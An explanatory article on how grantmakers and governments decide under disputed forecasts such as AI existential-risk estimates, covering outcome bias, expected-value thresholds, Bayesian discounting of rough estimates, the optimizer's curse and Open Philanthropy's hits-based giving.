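# Basing large funding and policy decisions on disputed forecasts

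## What it means to decide well on a disputed forecast

A disputed forecast is one that informed people disagree about widely and that the available evidence doesn't settle. The most prominent examples today are forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some concern timelines, or when AI will reach a given level of capability. Others concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Funders and governments must decide whether to spend money or make rules based on such forecasts, and doing nothing until the experts agree is also a decision with drawbacks.

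Grantmakers face the problem with private money. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a large grantmaker and a leading funder of work on AI risk. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find how given resources can do the most good. Funders in this movement take probabilities seriously but seldom run a full calculation for each grant. The blogger theviolethour reports in *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* that staff at the Future Fund, a short-lived grantmaker in the same movement, wrote rough calculations for only a minority of grants, though standard figures for the likelihood of various disasters served as background for many more.

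Governments spend taxpayers' money, and their rules bind even people who reject the forecasts behind them. An American example from outside AI is the social cost of carbon, a dollar figure for the harm done by one more ton of carbon dioxide. The figure depends on how much the planet will warm and how that warming will affect economies many decades from now, and economists disagree about both. A US interagency group still needed a number for weighing climate policies. *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck, 2015) reports that the group settled on about $33 a ton, and later $39.

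### Good decisions and good outcomes

Decision quality is how well a choice follows from the information, options and values available at the time, whatever happens afterwards. A gambler who stakes $100 on a fair coin flip that pays $300 for heads has made a good bet, even if the coin lands tails and the $100 is lost, as happens half the time.

Decision analysts consider it elementary that a decision should be judged by what was known when it was made, not by how it turned out. Most other people find this hard to apply, as Baron and Hershey (1988) showed in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* with 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania. The students read short medical cases and rated the thinking behind each decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation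 would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across all the matched pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70 points. Participants whom the researchers asked about it said that outcomes should not affect the ratings, but outcomes affected their own ratings anyway. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered online replication with 692 people, found the effect again.

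According to Baron and Hershey, though, outcomes are sometimes fair evidence. An observer who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably take a disaster as a hint of carelessness. People can also learn about the odds from a run of similar decisions. A funder with several hundred finished grants, for example, can learn from the share that failed. There is no such run of cases for human extinction. If the catastrophe never comes, no one can tell from that alone whether the money spent against it was a wise bet or a waste, so the spending has to be judged on the reasons people had for it at the time.

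### Rigour and the look of it

The quality of those reasons therefore matters a great deal. Rigour is the degree to which a claim rests on methods and evidence that others can check and that could have shown it false. The appearance of rigour comes from numbers, models or procedures that look checkable but add little support to the claim.

Stating a figure more precisely than the evidence allows can make a decision look well founded when it is not. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski 2011) takes its main example from the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates for the US Congress what pending laws will cost. In March 2010 the office wrote to the Speaker of the House that the health care bills then before Congress would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over 2010–2019. The twenty-five-page letter gave no range and did not document the method behind the number, and newspapers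 printed the figure as fact. Yet for the decade after 2019 the office offered only a "broad range", of a quarter to a half percent of national income, because so much could change. Manski points out that the estimate for the first decade was uncertain too.

Manski attributes such cases to a trade-off he calls the law of decreasing credibility, in which stronger assumptions allow stronger conclusions but make them less believable. Analysts often choose the stronger conclusions because their clients want them. Manski repeats a story, perhaps apocryphal, in which President Lyndon Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number," when an economist presented a forecast as a range of values.

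A model can also make its builder's assumptions look like findings. Pindyck criticizes the models behind the social cost of carbon for this. Adding up harms over many decades requires a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which future harms are reduced to express them in today's money. Harm worth $100 fifty years from now counts as about $9 at a rate of 5 percent and about $61 at 1 percent. The economist William Nordhaus used a relatively high rate and arrived at $11 per ton of carbon dioxide. Nicholas Stern used a low one, and his results imply more than $200. Their models also differed, but Pindyck finds that this mattered little compared with the rate, on which economists have no consensus. The interagency group chose 3 percent because all its members could accept it. A reader who sees only the model's final figure can't tell that it depends mostly on this one contestable assumption.

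Pindyck does want to use numbers. He would ask experts how likely they think a few catastrophic outcomes are, and then run a calculation simple enough for anyone to follow. The result would still rest on opinion, but everyone could see whose opinion it was and where it entered the calculation.

Some forecast probabilities have no evidence behind them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay critical of AI risk forecasts, imagines two people who announce an 80 percent chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Nobody would take that figure seriously without asking for the evidence. But people are used to probabilities that come from a method, such as an insurer's accident rates, so stating a guess as a percentage can make them trust it more than they should. The essay allows that such forecasts may still help companies and other private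 decision-makers. This concession matters because a decision can be good even when the forecast behind it is not rigorous. Someone who must choose today and has only a guess can still choose well or badly given that guess.

### When a disagreement changes the decision

The usual tool for choosing under uncertainty is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For the heart patient, surgery offers a 92 percent chance of fifteen more years and an 8 percent chance of none, or an expected 13.8 years. Without surgery he can expect ten. On those figures alone, the physician decided well in both versions of the story, and the relief from pain also favours surgery.

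The same arithmetic yields a rule for precautions. Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L, and a measure that costs C would remove a fraction r of the risk. Without the measure the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss plus the cost is C + (1 − r)pL. The measure is worth its cost when the second sum is smaller than the first, that is, when C is less than rpL, or

p > C / (rL).

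The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which the action is worth its cost.

To see how the rule applies to a dispute, suppose a disaster would cost $1,000 billion and a measure would remove a tenth of the risk, so rL is $100 billion. One forecaster puts the probability of the disaster at 0.4 percent and another at 3 percent. These figures are close to the median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 in a 2022 tournament. The lower median came from superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and the higher from AI experts. The table shows the measure's expected benefit minus its cost, for an expensive version and a cheap one that works equally well.

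| Cost of the measure | Threshold | Net value if p is 0.4% | Net value if p is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | −$0.6 billion | +$2.0 billion |
| $100 million | 0.1% | +$0.3 billion | +$2.9 billion |

A dispute over a probability matters to a decision only when the estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold for acting. If the measure costs $1 billion, the two forecasters disagree about whether to adopt it. If it costs $100 million, they both favour it, so decision-makers don't need to know which forecaster is right, even though the estimates still differ more than sevenfold.

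The other terms in the formula are also open to dispute. If the measure removes a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, the threshold for the expensive version rises to 10 percent and both forecasters should refuse it. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a law because one doubts that it would work. For existential risk, the difficult term is L, the loss. If the measure removes a tenth of the risk but the loss is set a thousand times higher, the threshold for the expensive version drops to 0.001 percent. Almost any forecast then exceeds it, and the decision depends on a valuation of humanity's future that nobody has a method for checking.

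### What it is worth to wait

If the forecasters disagree about whether to act, it may be worth finding out more first. The value of information is how much a decision improves, on average, if the decision-maker learns something before choosing. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that analysts usually state this value in money when the decision-maker is neutral about risk.

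If the two forecasts for the $1 billion measure are equally credible, the average probability is 1.7 percent, the expected benefit is $1.7 billion, and acting now has an expected net gain of $0.7 billion. If research could first reveal which forecaster is right, there would be an even chance of learning that the probability is 3 percent, in which case the measure would go ahead for an expected net gain of $2 billion, or that it is 0.4 percent, in which case the money would not be spent. Learning first is therefore worth $1 billion on average, so the information adds $0.3 billion.

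That is the most that waiting can be worth here. Its actual value is lower because research rarely settles a question outright and a delayed measure may do less good. If the measure would lose more than a fifth of its effect in the meantime, acting at once is better even if a perfect answer is on the way. For the $100 million measure, the information is worth nothing because either answer leads to the same action.

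Doctors have a version of this reasoning. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two cut-offs for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower cut-off and treat without further tests above the upper one. A test is worth its risks only between the two, where the result could change what the doctor does.

A doctor can set those cut-offs from data on how reliable the test is and how well the treatment works. With AI, even the assumption that the two forecasts are equally credible is disputed. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* calls this kind of situation deep uncertainty. It exists when experts or the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that describes how things work, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the possible results, all of which the threshold formula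 needs.

Careful people disagree about whether to keep calculating in that situation. Theviolethour compares a poker player who knows the deck and the rules, and does better by working out the odds, with someone who has never heard of a card game and should first ask what everybody at the table is doing. Theviolethour suspects that much AI forecasting resembles the newcomer's position, and that arguments over percentages hide deeper disagreements about how the world works. The same post quotes a defender of explicit probabilities, who argues that people have to set priorities anyway and will roughly weigh stakes against likelihoods, so writing the numbers down helps discipline their thinking. Both points seem right within limits, since a written probability lets others criticise a judgement but does not show that the forecaster understands the subject.

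### Five positions

The debate over how to act on disputed forecasts has five main positions. Some donors think charitable money should go only to work supported by strong evidence. Advocates of hits-based giving would fund many projects that are likely to fail, in the hope that a few very large successes make up for the failures. A third view is that governments may impose costly restrictions only for reasons the public can check, and that a bare probability of catastrophe does not meet this standard. Analysts of deep uncertainty, such as Lempert (2025) in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warn that advice based on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. They look for robust plans, which do acceptably well under many forecasts even if they are best under none. Others want rules that make developers and governments gather evidence now,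 together with conditional commitments, which are promises to take a specified action if specified evidence appears.

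## The case for funding only what has strong evidence

GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded in 2007, comes closest to funding only what strong evidence supports. It looks for charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar, such as those that prevent malaria. One of its funds pays only for programmes backed by many randomised controlled trials, experiments in which chance decides who gets help. GiveWell also marks down results that it doesn't fully trust. The claim that deworming children raises their later incomes rests almost entirely on follow-ups to one experiment. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal reports that GiveWell therefore multiplies the measured gain by 0.13.

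### Hurford on unproven causes

Peter Hurford, a donor in the effective altruism movement, defended funding only what has strong evidence in a 2013 essay on unproven causes. He agreed that the far future matters more than anything else and that people today can influence it. But he doubted that anyone knew how to do so reliably, so he went back to giving to GiveWell's top charities.

Hurford's main evidence was the record of cost estimates in global health. A widely used figure put the cost of a year of healthy life from deworming at $3.41. GiveWell checked the spreadsheets, found five errors and arrived at $326.43. GiveWell had also once ranked the charity VillageReach first, at under $1,000 per life saved, but later was unsure whether the charity had had any effect. Hurford argued that if estimates go this wrong in a field with data, nobody should trust the looser ones behind speculative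 causes. His cases show that a careful-looking estimate can be wrong by a factor of nearly a hundred, but not how often estimates fail, because he picked them to make a point.

Hurford added that experts judge poorly when they get no feedback, and that several biases favour grand projects. People overrate their own control over events and like impressive claims. They also forget how quickly the odds of success fall as a plan gets longer. If a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only 35 percent. He admitted that other biases lead people to neglect existential risk, but he expected the biases in favour of working on it to be worse, because there is so little evidence to correct them.

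One of Hurford's examples is a $2 lottery ticket that might win $100, where the buyer knows only that the chance of winning is between 1 in 150 and 1 in 10. He found this bet unattractive. But someone who thought every chance in that range equally likely would value the ticket at about $5.30 and should buy it. To refuse, a person needs some further reason to distrust the seller's range.

Hurford made an exception for spending meant to teach donors something, and said he looked forward to funding speculative causes once they were better proven. He later ran the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on risks from AI, one of the fields he had advised donors to avoid. His change of career doesn't refute the essay. A reader who came back to it couldn't tell when he had changed his mind, and asked him to explain.

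### Why a rough estimate needs a discount

In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued against trusting rough estimates of a charity's expected value, because ranking charities by them ignores how well founded each one is. He was answering donors who multiply several guesses together, admit that the result is rough, and use it anyway because it is as likely to be too low as too high.

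Karnofsky compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The website BeerAdvocate accounted for this in its rankings by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average score of 3.66. With this adjustment, three 5-star reviews give a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70.

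The imaginary reviews act as a prior, which is what someone believes before seeing the estimate. Suppose a donor's prior for the good a charity does per dollar follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. An analyst then produces an estimate x, whose error is also normal, with standard deviation σₑ. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a new expected value, called the posterior mean:

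posterior = (σₑ²·μ₀ + σ₀²·x) / (σ₀² + σₑ²)

The answer is a weighted average of the prior and the estimate. The larger the error in the estimate, the closer the answer stays to the prior. Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky.

Suppose the prior has a mean and standard deviation of 1, and an analyst estimates that a speculative project does 100 units of good per dollar, with a standard error of 10. The formula gives (100 × 1 + 1 × 100) / (1 + 100), or about 2. For a better-studied project with an estimate of 10 and a standard error of 1, it gives (1 × 1 + 1 × 10) / (1 + 1), or 5.5. The better-studied project ranks higher, although its original estimate was a tenth as large.

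After the discount, a larger claim can have a lower expected value than a smaller one. Karnofsky applies the discount to Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if refused. A naive calculation favors paying, since a large enough threat outweighs any small probability. Karnofsky sets the prior mean at 0 and its standard deviation at 1, and assumes that a claim of size X has an error that is also X. The expected value after the discount is then X/(X² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1 and only about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000.

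This ceiling rises when several independent estimates agree. In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky showed that with one such estimate the posterior can never exceed 0.5, however large the claim. With four it can reach 1, and with a hundred it can reach 5. He concluded that when information is poor, a donor gains more by checking a charity's story from many angles than by refining a single calculation. GiveWell had come to work in roughly this way, checking whether a charity's estimated cost-effectiveness passed a certain level but not using the estimates to rank the charities above it.

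The result depends on the assumption that an estimate's error grows as fast as the estimate itself. Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of the charity adviser Giving What We Can, doubted that it grows so quickly. Karnofsky replied that with a back-of-the-envelope estimate, the chance that the project is really no better than average stays about the same however large the estimate is. That seems right for the mugger, who can name any figure he likes, but less obviously right for an estimate whose size comes from something countable, such as the number of people living in a flood zone.

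### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimate adds a further error. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, showed that people who choose this way should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased, because the top option is likely to be one that was overestimated.

Suppose ten charities are equally good, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will on average be about 1.5 too high. With three charities the average overestimate is 0.85, and with thirty it is about 2. A movement that searches widely for the best cause should therefore expect to overestimate its top choice by more than a donor who compares only a few.

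The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, fixed a simulation error that had made it appear to weaken too quickly. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation of error apart, they put the average overestimate at 0.54, up from 0.22 in their original paper. The best option still has the highest estimate 73 percent of the time. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the problem is the inflated estimate and that the choice itself may be fine. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the option with the highest estimate is still the one to pick.

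When some estimates are much less reliable than others, the optimizer's curse can lead to bad choices. Titotal simulated 30 projects whose true effects came from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. Half were "grounded", with errors of 50 lives, and half "speculative", with errors of 200. Picking the highest estimate meant picking a speculative project 93 percent of the time, and most of those picks were wrong. A donor who ignored the speculative projects and funded the best-looking grounded one saved nearly twice as many lives as one who picked the highest estimate overall.

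Smith and Winkler's remedy is the same kind of discount as Karnofsky's. With a prior mean of zero, each estimate is multiplied by 1/(1 + (σₑ/σ₀)²). In the simulation, this factor is 0.8 for grounded estimates and 0.2 for speculative ones, and a donor who ranks projects by the corrected figures does better than one who uses any of the simpler rules.

The simulation assumes that the true effects of speculative projects vary no more than those of grounded ones. If the speculative projects' true effects had a standard deviation of 400 instead of 100, the correct factor for them would also be 0.8, and the best of them would be far better than anything in the grounded group. Supporters of hits-based giving believe something like this.

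### How much depends on the prior

A normal prior has thin tails, so it gives values far from the average almost no probability. Under the prior in the worked example, about one in ten billion studies of the better-evidenced kind should produce an estimate of 10 or more. A donor who saw such an estimate would have good reason to think the prior was wrong.

The researcher Carl Shulman wrote in the comments on Karnofsky's second essay that, under a normal prior, no conceivable evidence could persuade a donor that one charity was a hundred times as good as another that already beat 90 percent of the field. Yet smallpox vaccination and the crop research of the Green Revolution seem to have been about that good. Karnofsky agreed that nobody should literally hold a normal prior over lives saved, but he thought a lognormal prior was defensible. Under that prior, the logarithm of the value follows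 a bell curve, so very large values are rare but believable.

Changing the shape of the prior can reverse the ranking. The first two rows of the table use the estimates and errors from the worked example, with priors that have the same mean and standard deviation but different shapes. In the last two rows, the priors are lognormal with a median of 1, and the speculative estimate has a much larger error, a factor of ten in either direction, compared with a factor of about 1.6 for the modest one.

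| Prior for the good done per dollar | Estimate of 100 shrinks to | Estimate of 10 shrinks to |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Lognormal, mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 91 | 9.5 |
| Lognormal, 95% of charities between 0.1 and 10 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| Lognormal, 95% of charities between 0.01 and 100 | 38 | 10 |

With a lognormal prior and the original errors, both estimates barely change and the speculative project ranks far ahead. This is partly because an error of 10 on an estimate of 100 is only 10 percent, much smaller than the error in any speculative forecast. In the third row, a more realistic error restores Karnofsky's ranking. In the fourth row, assuming that charities vary more is enough to reverse it again.

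So the argument supports some discount for rough estimates, but the size of the discount depends on how much charities really differ, and there is little data on this. According to *On priors*, published estimates for global health programmes run from about $1 to $10,000 per year of healthy life, roughly the spread in the last row. But the sample is small, not random, and limited to global health, and part of the spread must come from errors in the estimates. Ord thought that even a lognormal prior made the greatest successes too improbable.

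### Corrections that need missing knowledge

Christian Smith, who spent two and a half years as an analyst at GiveWell, thinks the procedure requires knowledge donors don't have. Luke Muehlhauser's earlier post, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Smith replies in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) that it is straightforward only for an organisation with plenty of past estimates and accurate measurements of what its projects achieved. An oil company that has drilled hundreds of wells might qualify. Most charities have never measured their results precisely, and a new cause has no past results to measure.

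Smith borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" for a solution that replaces a hard problem with a harder one. To correct an unreliable estimate, the donor needs a reliable prior and a reliable figure for the error, and these are often more obscure than the estimate itself. The prior can itself be a guess. When Smith tried to estimate the chance that someone would build a working computer copy of a human brain in his lifetime, he thought of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settled on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise.

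Karnofsky thought the adjustment could rarely be made well by explicit calculation, so he preferred to present his intuition openly as an intuition and let critics attack it. Smith finds this sensible but not Bayesian, since anyone who really had a prior in mind could write it down and do the calculation. Titotal adds that relying on gut feeling doesn't avoid the optimizer's curse, because a donor who ranks causes by instinct is still picking the top of a list of error-prone judgements.

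This objection weakens the formula more than the policy. A donor with no trustworthy way to correct speculative estimates has a further reason to prefer projects whose estimates need little correction. Smith's own advice supports this preference, since he recommends looking for opportunities that seem good under several different models and favouring those whose results will be visible. But his objection also removes the proof that well-evidenced projects do more good. Preferring them is still a sensible habit, and how far a donor should take it is a matter of judgement.

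### Thorstad on evidence for existential risk

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the case about existential risk in particular. He criticizes longtermism, roughly the view that an action's effects on the far future largely determine its value. In Pierson and Gibert's interview *David Thorstad*, he says that when effective altruism turned towards longtermism, it moved away from work that was very effective and well supported by evidence to work that was less effective and less well supported.

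Thorstad disputes very large claims. Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, two philosophers who defend longtermism, argue that cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save far more lives in expectation than the best malaria programmes. Such estimates count people who might live over millions of years. Thorstad points out that many longtermists also rely on what he calls the time of perils hypothesis, the idea that the risk of extinction is high now but will fall by many orders of magnitude, and stay low, if humanity gets through the present period.

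The value of reducing extinction risk depends heavily on this hypothesis. Suppose humanity has a 20 percent chance of dying out in every century. It would then survive four more centuries on average, and halving the risk in this century alone would raise that average to 4.5. Now suppose that after this century the risk drops to 0.01 percent per century and stays there. The same halving would raise the average from 8,000 centuries to 9,000. The gain is 2,000 times larger because of an assumption about risks that nobody alive will be able to observe.

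Thorstad holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and he thinks the evidence for this one falls far short. Nick Beckstead, another philosopher in the movement, had earlier argued the opposing view in his reply to Karnofsky. He thought it would not be astonishing if some action had a very small effect on the risk of extinction, and that even such an effect would make the action enormously valuable. Beckstead's point makes a small effect believable, but the effect is enormously valuable only if the future is long and safe. Thorstad questions that assumption, and Beckstead's point does not support it.

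The criticism is weaker against work that would bring benefits within a lifetime. Thorstad praises effective altruists for warning about pandemics before COVID-19. He objects that longtermists call such work the best use of money because of the future generations it might save, and that preventing malaria might be a better use if those generations weren't counted. He also notes that some people worried about AI no longer appeal to the far future. Against them he has to argue that the danger itself is small. He believes it is, but that is a dispute about the forecast, which calculations about future centuries can't settle.

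### What cannot be tested in advance

Critics of a strict evidence standard object that it rules out work nobody can test beforehand. Researchers can test malaria nets by giving them to some villages and not to others, but they can't run a comparable trial of ways to prevent human extinction. Even programmes now backed by trials began as untested ideas that somebody paid for, so there would be no proven programmes to fund if every donor had waited for proof.

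Defenders can reply that strong evidence doesn't have to come from a trial. A good example from Shulman's comments is the search for dangerous asteroids. With a few million dollars a year for about two decades, astronomers tracked 90 percent of the asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs and checked whether any would hit the Earth. The purpose was to prevent extinction, but anyone could measure progress by counting the asteroids found.

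Karnofsky argued similarly in *Trading Off Upside vs. Track Record* (2012). He considered it much easier to judge whether a project is likely to work than how large its success might be, and noted that a year after Facebook's launch, its founder still described it as a modest network for colleges. But he was willing to fund a project with no track record if it had strong people and a plan for learning from real-world results. This version of the standard allows the evidence to come after the first grant, if it comes early enough to stop a mistake. Hurford's exception for spending on knowledge also allows this.

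That answers much of the objection, but a project still fails the looser test if its only sign of success is that no catastrophe happens. Defenders of the standard can argue that the money is better spent on malaria nets, which save lives that researchers can count. This is a good reply to a donor choosing between fighting malaria and preventing extinction, but it doesn't help one who has already decided to spend on preventing extinction. No project in that field has a trial showing that it lowers the risk, so the donor has to rely on weaker evidence to choose among them.

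## The case for funding large bets without strong evidence

A donor who asks for strong evidence before every grant may miss the projects that would have done the most good. Karnofsky argued this in 2016 in *Hits-based Giving*, an essay on the Open Philanthropy website, five years after he had warned donors against taking rough estimates literally. By then he was one of two people who had to approve every Open Philanthropy grant. He called giving without strong evidence a "hits business", where a few great successes make up for many failures, and was willing to fund work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail.

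### Why accept so many failures

Karnofsky compared two $1 million grants. The first was certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The second had a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. He regarded them as equally promising because each would prevent 500 deaths in expectation. To prefer risky grants, he also needed a reason to think that the best risky projects do more good in expectation than the best safe ones.

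Karnofsky chose historical examples of funding for the size of their effects and left open whether those effects were good. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crop yields in poor countries, which helped set off the Green Revolution, a rise in harvests that many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick, a philanthropist and feminist, was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. American conservatives spent heavily on long-term efforts to change legal thinking. They could not predict whether these efforts would work, but they changed how the legal profession operates.

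He also thought philanthropists were well placed to take such risks. They have less money than governments, but they don't have to make a profit or persuade a wide public. They can support an idea that will take decades to produce results, or one whose importance only specialists can see.

The last part of the argument is that strong evidence usually takes years of well-funded work, so by the time it exists, other donors have often explored the idea thoroughly. A funder who insists on it will tend to arrive late, when extra money does less. This is true of many fields but not all. Malaria prevention, for example, has excellent evidence and can still use more money. Open Philanthropy itself later described GiveWell's top charities as increasingly hard to beat. Since renaming itself Coefficient Giving, it has committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations.

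### The rules Karnofsky gave up

Karnofsky asked whether each of the usual rules of careful giving would have discouraged something like the Green Revolution. If so, he dropped the rule for large bets without strong evidence, though he still thought it sound elsewhere.

He first dropped the requirement for strong evidence. Nobody can run a test that reliably predicts whether a campaign to change a law will succeed, and most of the past big successes he knew of began without strong evidence. Without such evidence, a funder can rarely claim a high probability of success, so he stopped requiring that too.

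He also would not defer to expert opinion. He would worry if nobody experienced in a field agreed with a grant, but he was prepared to take sides where experts disagreed. He would not avoid controversy either. The pill was controversial, and he thought this was why governments and other funders had neglected the research and why McCormick's money made such a difference.

Karnofsky chose not to put very heavy weight on avoiding conflicts of interest and closed intellectual circles. He lived with friends from the effective altruism movement and might end up funding some of the people whose advice he valued most. If a handful of projects account for most of a funder's impact, a rule against funding friends could exclude one of them. Karnofsky admitted that such ties greatly raise the risk of poor judgement. They also make agreement less informative, because friends who have discussed an idea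 for years don't form their opinions independently.

Finally, Karnofsky accepted that Open Philanthropy would look overconfident and underinformed. The ideal grant supports an important idea that most people have not yet recognised, so most of them will see only speculation and thin evidence. He added that the funder might really be overconfident, however hard it tried not to be. This describes the risk fairly, but outsiders would still struggle to tell a careful funder with an unpopular idea from a careless one.

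### Why the write-up came after the decision

Open Philanthropy had made a point of explaining its reasoning in public, and Karnofsky feared that this was distorting its choices. Staff considering a grant were likely to think ahead to the public write-up. If the case was complicated and rested on many small pieces of information, they might drop the grant because it would be hard to defend there. A funder who does this ends up favouring causes that are easy to explain, which already appeal to other donors.

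His example was macroeconomic stabilisation, the use of government policy to limit booms and recessions. Open Philanthropy's staff had formed their views on it over years of reading and talking to experts. Karnofsky thought other funders neglected the subject partly because it was hard to summarise.

Open Philanthropy separated the job of choosing grants from the job of explaining them to the public. A staff member recommended a grant in an internal document, and once the decision-makers had approved the basic ideas, other staff rewrote the document for the public. This let the person choosing the grant concentrate on whether it was a good one.

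The separation removes one source of bias, but writing for sceptical strangers can also expose a weak argument before the money is spent. Writing an internal document can expose some weak arguments too, though its readers are colleagues who share many of the writer's assumptions. Karnofsky accepted that the published write-ups would often fail to convince. He still wanted them to give the main arguments on both sides, the key premises, the process, and what a reader could do to reach a confident view. The write-ups would not always give people who didn't already trust Open Philanthropy enough reason to take its word.

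### The safeguards he kept

Karnofsky thought funders should ask how important, neglected and tractable a problem is, rather than simply back whatever excited them. He thought they should also imagine a grant's best plausible result, to get a rough idea of its importance, and its worst, to judge how much caution it needs.

Karnofsky wanted grants to come from people with deep knowledge of the field, or from someone they had good reason to trust. He wanted few decision-makers, because compromises among many people are usually defensible but rarely extraordinary. Senior staff would question the specialist about possible failures and gaps in the case, though less closely as trust grew. They would then support strong leaders and attach few conditions to the money.

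To limit the danger from friendships, staff had to tell decision-makers about relevant connections, look for the best counter-arguments and consult colleagues without such ties. Karnofsky also distinguished a willingness to take risks from arrogance. A funder should admit its doubts, study the case against its own ideas, and never deceive or coerce people for a cause.

Most of these safeguards rely on the funder's own judgement, which outsiders have reason to question. Disclosure to colleagues does little for the public, and in August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about its staff's personal relationships with the organisations it worked with.

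### What changed by 2025

Coefficient Giving published a new version of *Hits-Based Giving* in November 2025. It keeps the example of the 500 deaths and the comparison with venture capital, but replaces the example of the conservative legal movement with the polio vaccine, which Jonas Salk developed with money from the March of Dimes despite scientists' doubts. The advice on choosing grants is stricter, and several of Karnofsky's most provocative passages are gone.

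| Subject | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Not required | Not required, but the project needs clear goals and visible outputs |
| The people funded | Strong leaders, often with unusual views | Strong track records, even if the approach is unproven |
| Checks on the funder's judgement | Questions from senior staff, a search for counter-arguments | Also forecasts that staff record and follow up, and a minimum expected return |
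| Justifying every grant in writing | Rejected at length | Not discussed |
| Closed circles and conflicts of interest | Accepted as a risk, with safeguards | Not discussed |
| Looking overconfident and underinformed | Accepted | Staff should act "decisively but not overconfidently" |

In the new version, Coefficient Giving also now treats great uncertainty as a practical reason to choose a lower-risk grant, even if the riskier one looks better on paper. This is because it suspects that its models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and because failed bets can have real downsides. The change brings back some of the caution in Karnofsky's earlier argument for discounting rough estimates.

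Coefficient Giving does not explain the omissions, and they don't show that its practice changed. It may have been writing for a wider audience. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) reported that the organisation was about to start advising other major donors, who may not need to know about Karnofsky's living arrangements.

By 2025 the funder could also cite results. It had supported David Baker's work on designing proteins with AI from 2017, and Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. Animal welfare groups that it funded persuaded more than 2,700 companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. The funder also lists disappointments, including research on genetically altering mosquitoes to fight malaria, which has not yet saved any lives, and a campaign for pandemic preparedness, for which most of the proposed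 funding never came through. Including failures makes the list more credible, but the funder picked all the examples and gives no overall success rate.

### How many failures stand behind each success

Karnofsky's historical cases all worked, so they can't show how often such bets fail. He acknowledged this survivorship bias in a footnote. The wider history he had drawn on has the same problem. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Scholar's Analysis of Grant Making Successes*, Joel Fleishman and two assistants at Duke University compiled a casebook of 100 foundation programmes, all successful or promising. In Open Philanthropy's *Philanthropy's Success Stories*, Karnofsky called his own notes on the casebook loose impressions.

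He replied in the footnote that he had not picked the winners from a huge field. Before their famous gifts, these donors would probably have been on fairly short lists of the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issues. That limits how many donors might have failed, but not how many failed grants each of them made.

One large success can make up for many failures. GiveWell estimated in 2019 that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, prevented a child's death for about $3,710. At that price, saving the billion lives attributed to the Green Revolution would cost $3.7 trillion. If the Rockefeller Foundation deserves credit for only one in a hundred of those lives, its grants did as much good as $37 billion spent on nets. The foundation's share of the credit is uncertain, because nobody knows how many of those people would have starved without its grants.

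Some celebrated successes look less impressive once their costs are counted. Peter Hurford and Marcus Davis expected vaccine research to be a clear success. In *Cost effectiveness of developing vaccines*, they estimate the cost per year of healthy life at $0.50 to $1,600 historically and $18 to $7,000 for a typical new vaccine. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, a post that applies venture capital ideas to charity, summarises a comparison of seven vaccines with bed nets. Four vaccines did considerably worse than bed nets. The better ones did about twice as well if 60 percent of people received them, and smallpox vaccination did up to 30 times as well if it wiped out the disease.

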